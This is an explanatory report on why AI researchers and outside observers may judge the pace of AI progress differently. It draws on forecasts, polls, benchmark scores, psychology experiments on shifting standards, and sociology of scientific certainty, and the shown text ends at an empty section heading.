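# Why AI researchers may judge their own field's progress as slow compared with outside observers

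## What it means to call AI progress slow or fast

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as translating a text or writing a program. In this report, insiders are people who do AI research or build AI systems, and outsiders are people who follow AI without working on it. Insiders have often described AI progress as slower than outsiders have. A perception gap is a difference between their answers to the same question about progress.

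Much depends on the words "the same question". A person who calls AI progress slow, or fast, may be answering any of these:

1. How able are AI systems today?
2. How fast have they improved over a stated past period?
3. How far are they from human-level ability?
4. When will they reach it?
5. Is the pace desirable?

A person's perceived pace is their answer to the question about past improvement alone, and it doesn't settle the other questions. People easily confuse these questions in conversation. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and later directed AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level ability in all areas, was still about a decade away. He also harshly criticized AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Roytburg (2025) reported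 in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* that one chief executive wrote that if this interview did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would. That executive treated a distant date for AGI as bad news about the technology as a whole. Yet Karpathy called the models "amazing" in the same interview, and he wrote afterwards that ten years ought to count as a very bullish timeline.

### Improvement and remaining distance

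How far AI still has to go depends on the endpoint, and people choose different ones. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted that he had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" only the day before he heard Karpathy speak of a decade of them. The two meant different things by "agent". Karpathy meant one that you would hire like an employee or an intern, which is a much higher bar than a program that does useful work in several steps.

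Formal definitions vary just as widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists some that require a machine to do most economically valuable work and others that require it to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. It also describes a scale by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that divides general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27% on that scale and GPT-5 scores 57%. Someone who trusts the scale would say that machines had come more than halfway to general intelligence by 2025, but on a test of paid freelance work from the same year, the best system scored 2.5%.

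That test, the Remote Labor Index, consists of 240 freelance projects worth a total of $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They include architecture, graphic design, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, which developed the test with Scale Labs, compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's result is at least as good.

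When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent reached that standard on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of the 240. By July 2026 a newer model, Fable 5, had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder give 16.1%, a difference too small to matter here.)

A researcher can look at these figures and say that AI improved enormously, since the rate rose more than sixfold in about eight months. The same researcher can add, without contradiction, that AI has covered little of the distance. In October 97.5 percentage points separated the best agent from a full score, and by July agents had gained 13.3 of them. The share of the original distance covered, which is the fractional progress on this test, is therefore

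(15.8 − 2.5) / (100 − 2.5) ≈ 0.14

or about one seventh. On 202 of the 240 projects the professional's work was still better. And a full score on freelance projects would not be human-level ability in general, so a person with a wider yardstick might put the fraction lower still.

Neither statement is enough to predict when agents will reach a full score. If they keep gaining 13.3 points every eight months, their average rate so far, they will need a little over four more years. If the score instead multiplies by six again, they will need only another eight months. The eight-month figure isn't a reliable forecast, because growth of that kind has to slow as scores approach the maximum. Both estimates use the same data and differ only in the future rate they assume.

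Karpathy expects change to continue at about its past rate, an assumption his critics dispute. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, calls it "rather crazy" to expect the decade after 2025 to resemble the one before it, given the growth in investment and the help that AI already gives to AI research. Karpathy and Zvi could agree on every past result and still differ by many years on when AGI will arrive.

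### What a date refers to

Forecasters also predict dates for different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it reaches widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on the economy or national security. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. That shows a lag can exist, but it is a poor guide to how long one would last for AI, because software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months).

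Even within one group of people, the wording of a question can change the forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. For the full automation of labor, the median was 2116, even though the survey defined HLMI as machines that outperform humans at every task, which might be expected to lead to full automation soon after. An earlier survey used a weaker definition of HLMI, under which machines only had to match an ordinary worker in most professions, so a date for HLMI means little without the definition behind it.

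### Whether the pace is desirable

The best-known recent figure on the pace of AI is about whether people find that pace desirable. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Another 27% called the pace about right, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

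The 64% who chose "too fast" were comparing AI's pace with the pace they would like, and the poll did not measure how fast they think AI is moving. The result therefore doesn't show that they perceive progress differently from a researcher who calls it slow. Someone who believes that AI has barely improved in a year may still want it slower, because laws and jobs need time to adjust, while someone who believes it is improving very quickly may be delighted. Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans, although members of both parties have access to the same products.

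Other pollsters have had similar results with similar wording. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share holding that view at 63% in February, with 16% unsure. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) put it at 71% in May, and YouGov itself treats the answer as a sign of concern.

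In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 US adults, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI development was moving faster than respondents had expected, which is closer to a question about perceived pace. In response, 51% said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. The age groups suggest that this question and the one about desirability measure different things. In YouGov's poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over thought the pace was too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. In Quinnipiac's, 54% of both baby boomers and Generation Z, the youngest adults, found it faster than expected. The older group seems to have liked the pace less without being more surprised by it, though the comparison is rough because the samples and age brackets differ. Surprise is also not the same as perceived pace, because a person who expected a revolution and believes one is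 under way will answer "about as fast".

Insiders also judge whether fast progress is desirable. Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. One person may want a slowdown because they think human-level AI is only a few years away, and another because they think chatbots are bad for schools. They would give the same answer in a poll but base it on quite different beliefs about progress.

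### Who the insiders and outsiders are

The labels "AI researchers" and "the public" cover more than two groups. Large surveys of researchers usually go to people who have published at the field's main conferences, including both academics and company staff. Company researchers can work with a system before anyone else knows it exists, while academics may have to wait for its release. Company leaders are also insiders, but they have to raise money. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Karpathy thinks this need has pushed them into unrealistic promises about the pace of progress, although he is himself "very bullish" on the technology.

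Roytburg lists forecasts that were circulating when Karpathy gave his interview. Elon Musk expected AGI in 2025 or 2026; Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027; and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030. Karpathy's estimate of a decade is slow compared with these forecasts but fast compared with the 2023 survey's estimate of 2047, though the definitions differ and the survey is two years older.

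Outsiders range from people who have never used a chatbot, through regular news readers, to superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions, and were not chosen for their knowledge of AI. Sarma and colleagues mention a tournament in which superforecasters and domain experts still differed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. In the same review, they warn against reading too much into any of these labels, because people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

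### Three views of the gap

There are three competing explanations for why a researcher might find progress slow. One is that the researcher underestimates it. People at the research frontier work on problems that current methods do not yet solve, so they see failures every day and stop thinking about problems once they are solved. Progress then looks slower to them than it is.

Others think outsiders are the ones who misjudge progress. Outsiders mostly see public demonstrations, chatbot conversations and scores on standard tests, and Karpathy argued in the October interview that all of these give an inflated sense of what the systems can do. Researchers know where the systems break, so on this view their estimate of slower progress is the better one.

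According to the most recent explanation, the gap has reversed, and people who use the newest systems for professional work, especially programming, have seen faster progress than a public that knows AI from older, free chatbots. In March 2026 Karpathy said he had hardly typed a line of code since December and doubted that a "normal person" realized what had happened, as Ma (2026) reports in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*.

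Karpathy thus took both sides within half a year, so an insider's opinion of the pace should be cited with its date. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he went from calling agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools" in two months. The Decoder reported that by April 2026 he was describing users of outdated models and professional users of the latest ones as two groups talking past each other.

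Calling AI progress slow or fast also requires a comparison group, which can be outsiders or other insiders. After the October interview, Karpathy described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than the talk at a San Francisco AI house party, but still quite optimistic compared with those of "AI deniers and skeptics". Survey results also differ on whether researchers or the public expect faster progress. In surveys from 2017 and 2018, the public expected human-level AI sooner than researchers did, while in a panel from 2025 and 2026, experts expected faster progress than the public did.

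## The view that working at the frontier makes progress look slow

AI researchers have complained about their field's slow progress for decades. According to a 2001 American Heritage article, by 1982 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. The article also quotes a remark from a roundtable of leading figures that "AI as science moves very slowly". Minsky also complained that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", a line that American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* cites in discussing whether AI had lost its way.

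Someone can think that frontier work distorts judgment and still accept that these researchers knew far more about AI than their listeners did. On this view, researchers' daily work gives them an unrepresentative sample of evidence about the field's pace, which makes progress look slower than it is. At least five mechanisms could have this effect, and they don't all bear on the same question about progress.

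### Most of what a researcher tries fails

Suppose a research team tries 20 ideas in a year and 2 of them work. Its members spend most of the year on the other 18, trying to find out why a program stopped learning or why a gain vanished when they repeated the experiment. A thousand such teams would have 2,000 successes and 18,000 failures. A newspaper reader might hear about the five best successes and none of the failures.

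The team and the newspaper reader will disagree about how often AI research works, since the team has seen 90% of its ideas fail. They will also disagree about how large a success is. If a typical success raises a test score by one point, and the best one in 400 raises it by ten, the reader will think a typical advance in AI is worth ten points. The team may never have such a result. If the newspaper covers five results a year from a thousand equally good teams, each team has a 0.5% chance of appearing in a given year and would wait 200 years on average.

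Neither the researcher nor the newspaper reader has observed the pace of the field, which depends on how many successes there are, how large they are and whether other people can build on them. A field with 2,000 usable results from 20,000 attempts is moving faster than a similar field with 50 usable results from 100 attempts, although its failure rate is much higher. A researcher who treats frequent failure as a sign of slow progress is therefore mistaken, and the newspaper reader avoids the same mistake only because they never hear about the failures.

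Better tools don't correct researchers' impression that progress is slow. Suppose a team's tools improve so that 10 ideas in 20 would work on last year's problems, up from 2. The team will move to harder problems, where again only 2 ideas in 20 work, and its members will be as frustrated as before. Their success rate could stay at 10% for a whole career while the problems they work on become much harder. To notice the change, they would have to retry the old problems, and they seldom have a reason to.

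Researchers read one another's papers, so they have more to go on than their own results. The mechanism therefore also requires that they give their own failures more weight than other people's successes. This is plausible, since they know their failures in detail and have learned to distrust some published successes, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

Some insiders do stay with one system and watch its failures become rarer, for instance when they test each new version of a product. They could still miss the improvement if they start counting more things as failures. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar shift among Harvard students. In the first of its seven studies, 21 students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second, in shades from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each dot was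 blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the experimenters kept the share at 50% for the first 200 dots and then lowered it in steps to 6%. As blue dots became rare, students in that group began to call dots blue that they had earlier rejected, while the comparison group kept to its original standard.

The effect persisted when the experimenters told students that blue dots would become less common, when they asked students to judge consistently, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent. It also extended beyond colors. As threatening faces became rare, students grew more likely to see a threat in faces they had previously judged harmless. Students acting as an ethics board grew more likely to reject borderline research proposals as clearly unethical ones became rare. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work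 to reduce a problem may fail to recognize their own success, because they judge each new case against the better conditions they have created.

A similar shift could occur when people judge errors by AI systems. A tester who used to count only nonsensical answers as failures might start counting clumsy paragraphs once nonsense has become rare, and so report as many failures as before. The comparison fits frontier research less closely, because the students' standard shifted as blue dots became rarer, whereas a team that keeps moving to harder problems sees no decline in its failures.

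A tester might not grow stricter, either. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point to a large body of work, most of it on visual search, in which rarity has the opposite effect. People looking for a rare target become more reluctant to identify an ambiguous item as one, and miss more real targets. A tester who behaved like that would overlook some of the remaining errors and think the system better than it was.

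### Judging the future by today's tools

The best-known argument that frontier work misleads researchers comes from a 2017 essay on AGI forecasts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He found that when the heads of AI laboratories explained in popular articles why AGI was decades away, they usually gave three reasons. They didn't know how to build it with existing technology. They had to work extremely hard for even the much smaller achievements of the day, and they thought the public didn't appreciate how hard this was. They also worked with AI systems every day and saw how stupid the systems still were.

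Yudkowsky begins his reply to the point about hard work by asking how many years pass before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything that the entire research community could once do with neural networks. (Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal connections.) When he asked this on Twitter, the most common answer was five years, which matched his own impression. He didn't know the respondents' qualifications, so the figure is a guess with some informal support.

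If the guess is roughly right, a task that took a leading laboratory months in 2012 was routine by 2017, and the laboratory had moved on to something else that took months. Companies don't pay high salaries for work that a student could finish in a week, so people in frontier jobs will always find their work difficult. A researcher who won't believe AGI is near until the work gets easier will therefore get no warning.

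The mistake that Yudkowsky has in mind is a specific one. Researchers who say that AGI is fifty years away are, he thinks, reporting how long it feels as if it would take to build with the tools and knowledge they have now. They leave out the improvement of the tools. A small calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose that a project needs 50 years of work at today's productivity, and that productivity doubles every five years. The time T that the project really takes is then the solution of

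(5 / ln 2) × (2^(T/5) − 1) = 50

where the left side adds up all the work done by time T, measured in years at today's rate. The answer is about 15 years. The doubling time is invented for the example, and so is the idea that anyone knows what the 50 years of work consist of. With AGI, as Yudkowsky himself stresses, nobody knows how many new insights are still missing, and better tools may or may not help people to find them.

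Yudkowsky supports the argument with cases from the history of technology. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933, when physicists had to split atoms laboriously by bombarding them with other particles, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting net energy from the process as "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the pessimists were wrong, so they don't show how often pessimists are wrong. He concedes this, noting that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same two years before it happens as it does fifty years before.

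A forecaster in that position may still have reasoned well. One reader of the essay gave the example of a person who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the person should expect to need 20 more. The forecast before the last roll is far off, even though it was the right one to make. If breakthroughs arrive like this, Wright's forecast was wrong by chance. To show that it was biased, one would need evidence that there were signs of success and that his daily struggle led him to discount them.

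Yudkowsky doubted that researchers were weighing signs of any kind. He described a conference at which most of the eminent researchers on a panel agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Recent scores had been between 50% and 60%. When he wrote, with a year of the forecast left, a new system had come close to 70%, still short of the 80% that would have proved the forecast wrong.

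The panelists' silence struck Yudkowsky because anyone with a method for saying what will be impossible in ten years should find it easier to say what will be impossible in two. The story is telling, but it is one man's account of one panel, and the panelists had other reasons to hesitate. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and Yudkowsky jokes that Hassabis would have put his company to work on anything they named that wasn't hard enough.

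This mechanism distorts forecasts and has no direct effect on perceived pace.

### Seeing one subfield

AI researchers specialize, and an advance that transforms one specialty may barely affect another. *This Could Be Important* (2019), Pamela McCorduck's memoir of her decades among AI researchers, lists some results from an annual collection of data on the field for 2017. Speech recognition had matched people on a limited task, two programs had beaten professional poker players, and another had reached the maximum score in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. A newspaper reader could have heard of all these advances, while a speech researcher would have had firsthand knowledge of only one.

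Suppose AI has ten subfields and each has one major advance every five years. A specialist sees one major advance in five years, while a reader who follows the whole field sees an average of two a year. The specialist underestimates progress by assuming that all of AI moves as slowly as one subfield. The reader can also overestimate it by adding the advances together as if a single system had made them all. McCorduck notes that the champion programs of 2017 faltered when anyone changed their task even slightly.

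Researchers who follow only their own subfield misjudge progress most when a method arrives from another one. DeepMind first built a program that could beat the best players of Go, a board game long thought too hard for computers. A later version, AlphaZero, started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and became the strongest player of chess as well. A programmer who had spent years refining conventional chess software would have seen steady, modest gains during that time, and would have had little reason from that work to expect a better chess player to come out of research on Go.

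Yudkowsky makes a related distinction between average and peak knowledge. He argues that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed people in the world know enough to achieve it. Most researchers are not among those people, he says, but they still tend to judge what is possible by their own knowledge and forget that someone else may have techniques they have never heard of.

However, AI researchers are outsiders to most of AI. A vision researcher, like the public, hears about robotics mainly through its best results. If working at the frontier makes progress look much slower, researchers should think their own subfield is progressing more slowly than neighboring subfields and than AI as a whole. Estimates that cover only a researcher's own subfield, such as those the economist Robin Hanson collected, would then understate how fast the same researchers think AI as a whole is progressing.

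### Many small steps or one jump

McCorduck reports that the error rate of programs that label pictures fell from 28% in 2010 to less than 3% in 2016, while people get about 5% wrong. If the rate fell steadily to 3%, it dropped by about 31% a year, or 3% a month. At that pace, if one program mislabeled 100 pictures in a test, its successor a month later would mislabel 97. Someone who worked with every version would not find that remarkable, but someone who looked only in 2010 and 2016 would have seen the whole drop from 28% to 3%.

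Insiders tend to describe progress as a series of small steps. In Stanford's *Defining AI*, part of a 2016 report, a panel of AI researchers wrote that AI doesn't suddenly deliver life-changing products, and that its technologies improve in a "continual, incremental way". Larry Birnbaum, a computer scientist quoted by McCorduck, speaks of "living in the exponential", on a curve that seems to rise gradually at first and then climbs more and more steeply.

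Outsiders also hear about progress differently. Researchers follow error rates, which can take any value, while the news is more often about whether a machine has beaten the best human at something. Assuming the same steady decline in errors, the picture-labeling programs would have trailed the best human for more than four and a half years, then moved ahead in a month when nothing special happened to the technology.

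Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested how much this difference in form matters. They told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some participants saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the freezing record rated it at 7.5.

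That is a moderate difference, since ratings within each group typically varied by more than two points around the average. The team found the difference again when they drew a trend line through the temperatures and when they used records from five real lakes, where the averages were 6.7 and 7.8.

Liu and colleagues found a possible reason in a follow-up with 398 people, whom they asked whether the data changed markedly at some point. The underlying change was constant, so the graphs contained no such point, but 73% of those who saw the freezing record said there was one, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The first group also agreed more closely on the year of the supposed change. People who thought they had seen a sudden change also rated the impact higher.

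The experiment fits the idea that a researcher and a newspaper reader could follow the same trend and form different impressions of its size. It doesn't show that the researcher's impression is wrong. The impact of climate change on an imaginary town has no correct score, and the clearest error in the study, seeing a sudden shift that never took place, was more common among people given yes-or-no data, so someone who thinks outsiders exaggerate AI progress could also cite the study.

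People may also forget how things used to be. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied this with 2.18 billion tweets that people in the continental United States sent between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of tweets about the weather with current and past local temperatures. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But when the same unusual cold returned year after year, the extra tweets stopped after about five years. Unusual heat in humid places seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though those estimates are less precise. People treated the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier as normal, and the more recent of those years counted most.

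Moore and colleagues also used the tweets to check whether people had adapted to the weather or had merely stopped mentioning it. They measured the mood of tweets on other subjects and found that extreme temperatures were still associated with more negative language after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on conditions that still affected them. The researchers then applied the shifting standard to projections of severe warming over the 21st century. Temperatures were on average only slightly above what people would by then regard as normal, and in 26% of years they seemed cooler than expected.

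When a technology improves steadily, how much progress a person sees depends on how old a version they compare it with. If AI gains 10 points a year on some test, a person who compares it with the system of two years ago sees a gain of 20 points, while a person who compares it with the system of six months ago sees 5. If they keep comparing over the same intervals, each will see the same gain every year, however far AI has come in total. A researcher who uses every new model could therefore see less progress than someone who last tried a chatbot two years ago.

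But a gap between AI researchers and outside observers requires researchers' standards to move faster than other people's, and Moore and colleagues studied the general public. Their study was also observational, although it controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and regional differences. Unlike people tweeting about the weather, AI researchers can guard against shifting standards by checking their records of old test scores and, often, by running an old model next to a new one.

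### The AI effect

Standards can also move because people change their minds about what counts as intelligence. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* made the usual slogan for it, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", famous as Tesler's Theorem. The computer scientist Larry Tesler writes in his *CV* that his actual words, around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to find another name for whatever a machine or an animal can do.

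In her history *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's practical successes and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems. Reading printed text and recognizing speech were once central problems of AI, and later became ordinary engineering. *Defining AI* likewise complained that the field keeps "losing claim to its acquisitions".

McCorduck's observation better explains why insiders in particular would find progress slow, because it applies mainly to them, while Tesler's could apply to anyone. A researcher who thinks of AI as a list of open problems sees new problems replace the solved ones, so the list never gets shorter.

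The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested something close to Tesler's version. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they listed 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI can also do, such as using logic, using language and recognizing faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to people, such as having a sense of humor, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the second set. About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

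Santoro and Monin had also expected the first group, who had just read about machines that reason, to rate the abilities that people share with AI as less essential to being human. But this group rated shared abilities such as reasoning as highly as the others did, and gave more weight only to what machines lacked.

Even so, a change like this can lower a person's estimate of how far AI has come. Suppose, for illustration, that someone counts all 20 attributes equally and credits machines with the first ten, which puts AI at 50%. If that person then decides that each of the other ten matters one and a half times as much, the estimate falls to 10 / (10 + 15), or 40%, although no machine has become any worse. The participants rated what is essential to being human, not how intelligent machines were or how fast AI was improving.

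They were also members of the public. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin note that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made such systems familiar, and wonder whether people who now use them routinely still feel threatened by advances in AI. If familiarity weakens the reaction, AI researchers should show it least, and this form of the AI effect would lead outsiders, rather than researchers, to underrate progress.

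Levari and colleagues also ran their dot experiment in reverse, with 22 students, raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%. The students became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue. By analogy, a person who sees impressive AI results every week may become less willing to call any one of them impressive. Judging research papers is very different from judging the color of dots, but if the analogy holds, the effect should be stronger for researchers because they see more results than most people do.

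Moving the standard is sometimes justified, and even Yudkowsky, who thinks researchers underestimate how soon AGI could come, defends it in some cases. Because people are unsure how much intelligence different tasks require, the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. In his view, the main lesson of IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 was that a machine could play superb chess with methods that didn't carry over to much else. He thought people learned more about AI and less about the game from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because its methods were fairly general. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the programs work, which gives insiders an advantage.

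### What closeness shows first

None of these studies tested AI researchers. They make it plausible that people in general lose sight of gradual improvement or change their standards without noticing. But these effects would explain a perception gap only if they were stronger in people who work on AI than in people who read about it, and the experiments did not compare these groups.

The most serious objection is that researchers' closeness to the work also lets them see advances before anyone else. A team with 18 failures and 2 successes learns of the successes months before they are published. If one of them is the one result in 400 that reaches the newspapers, the team knew about it first. Staff at a company may also use a new model for some time before its release. Researchers may therefore see more failures than outsiders do and still have a more up-to-date picture of what works.

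Yudkowsky's own historical examples support the objection. He writes that three months before the first chain reaction, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was far away, because he was fully informed and could see how to do it. People outside the project would still have said it was fifty years away while the reactor was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Most of the world found out from the headlines about Hiroshima. Some respected intellectuals were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights had flown. Yudkowsky expects anyone further from the work than Fermi or the Wrights to be even more surprised than they were. His essay gives reasons to distrust a researcher's estimate of fifty years, but no reason to prefer an outsider's estimate.

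The balance probably differs among kinds of insiders. These mechanisms best fit an academic who has no contact with the leading project and so sees the daily failures without getting the early news. They fit company researchers less well, particularly when the systems they use are improving quickly. Closeness alone also can't explain Karpathy's change of mind about AI agents, since he was working closely with AI systems the whole time.

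## The view that outsiders overrate progress and researchers see the limits

A researcher who calls AI progress slow may be right. People who think outsiders overrate progress can accept that researchers have biases of their own. They only need to show that outsiders have more misleading evidence.

### Certainty at a distance

In 1972, the sociologist Harry Collins began studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and he was still following them more than forty years later. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he says sociologists found across the sciences that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the further people are from the work, the surer they are that it is perfect or that it is wrong.

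Collins traces this to the skill that experiments require. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside others and can't fully write down. When a second laboratory fails to repeat a result, the result may be false, or the second team may have done the experiment badly. Deciding between these requires knowing whether the team was competent, which is part of the dispute. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. People inside the dispute know how much the result depends on judgment, but someone who reads about it later sees only the finding.

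AI researchers have doubts of this kind about their own results. They may know that a team tried forty settings and reported the best one, or that another laboratory couldn't reproduce the gain, while people who read about the result in the news see only the score.

But Collins's claim is about certainty, and outsiders can be too certain in either direction. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for sorting public statements about AI, distinguishes narratives of hype, doom, denial and normalcy. Distance might explain why members of the public disagree so sharply, but it would explain why they overrate progress on average only if most of what they hear is favorable. There is some evidence for this. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter in a 2025 report on AI research, cites a study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz that found thirty years of press coverage consistently more optimistic than pessimistic.

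Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist of science, proposed a more detailed pattern. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance, draws on 140 interviews with engineers, military officers and defense officials. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and the ignorant to fear it. In his account, the people who produce knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain, because they know how they arrived at that knowledge. Uncertainty is lowest among people who are committed to the technology and use the knowledge without producing it. It is highest among those who distrust the institutions behind the technology or favor a rival technology. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the production of knowledge, the committed users sit at the bottom of a dip, which is the trough.

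The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, for example, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, "The more you know about models, the less you trust them." She still relies on the models, so her doubts don't mean they are useless.

In AI, the people in the trough are probably those who sell, buy or invest in systems that others have built. Some company leaders belong there, although they count as insiders. The general public's place is less clear, since many people have no commitment to AI and some distrust it. MacKenzie's pattern is therefore a stronger reason to prefer researchers' judgment over executives' than over the public's.

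Being less certain does not make someone more accurate. Engineers can be attached to what they build, and they may know only one part of it well. An engineer who worries about a missile's gyroscopes could still underrate the missile as a whole.

A well-argued limit can still be wrong, as one of Collins's own claims shows. In the 2015 interview he said that computers handled speech badly because they were not proper members of societies, and people learn language by growing up in one. Chatbots have since learned to converse fluently from enormous amounts of text. Collins was an outsider to AI, so his mistake is not evidence against AI researchers' judgment, and it fits his own rule about distance and certainty.

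### What a demonstration leaves out

A person who can translate a contract can almost certainly also summarize it and find a clause in it. Because human abilities tend to come together, someone who watches a machine do one impressive thing will assume it has the other abilities a person would need to do it. Using the single term "AI" for many different systems makes this mistake easier. *AI Perception vs. Reality* borrows a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who imagine a language whose only word for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines is "vehicle". Almost any statement about what vehicles can do would be true of only a few of them, and the same is true of statements about "AI".

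A demonstration is also poor evidence of how reliably a system does the task shown. If one system succeeds 90% of the time and another 99.99% of the time, a person who watches each of them once will probably see both succeed. Even the weaker system will succeed five times in a row more often than not (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If a presenter can record ten attempts and show the best one, a system that succeeds only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one good recording.

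Differences in reliability become apparent when people use an AI system for real work. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job without an error only 36% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it will do so 99.8% of the time.

Karpathy, who spent about five years on self-driving cars at Tesla, described the work that follows a demonstration as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview, quoted in the online discussion *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work. His team got through two or three of them.

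His rule makes it possible to compare the effort behind different levels of reliability. If r is the success rate, the number of nines is

n = −log₁₀(1 − r)

which gives 1.3 for a success rate of 95% and 4 for 99.99%. The step from 95% to 99.99% is then worth 2.7 nines, or about twice the work of everything before it. Someone in the audience sees a system that is 95% of the way to perfection, while the engineer knows that about a third of the work is done.

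The rule comes from one person's experience of one product, and each extra nine of reliability need not take the same amount of work. A new method may deliver several at once. Many uses also need fewer nines than driving does, because errors are easy to catch. A coding agent can write a faulty program, run it, read the error message and try again, so it can be wrong often and still finish the job.

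Formal tests can mislead in the same way as demonstrations. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute) describes a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. For similar reasons, *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent evaluation of such demonstrations.

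Outsiders can also underrate progress. A person who sees a chatbot fail at something a child can do may conclude that it can't do anything difficult, which is the same faulty inference in the other direction.

### Problems that grow as people solve them

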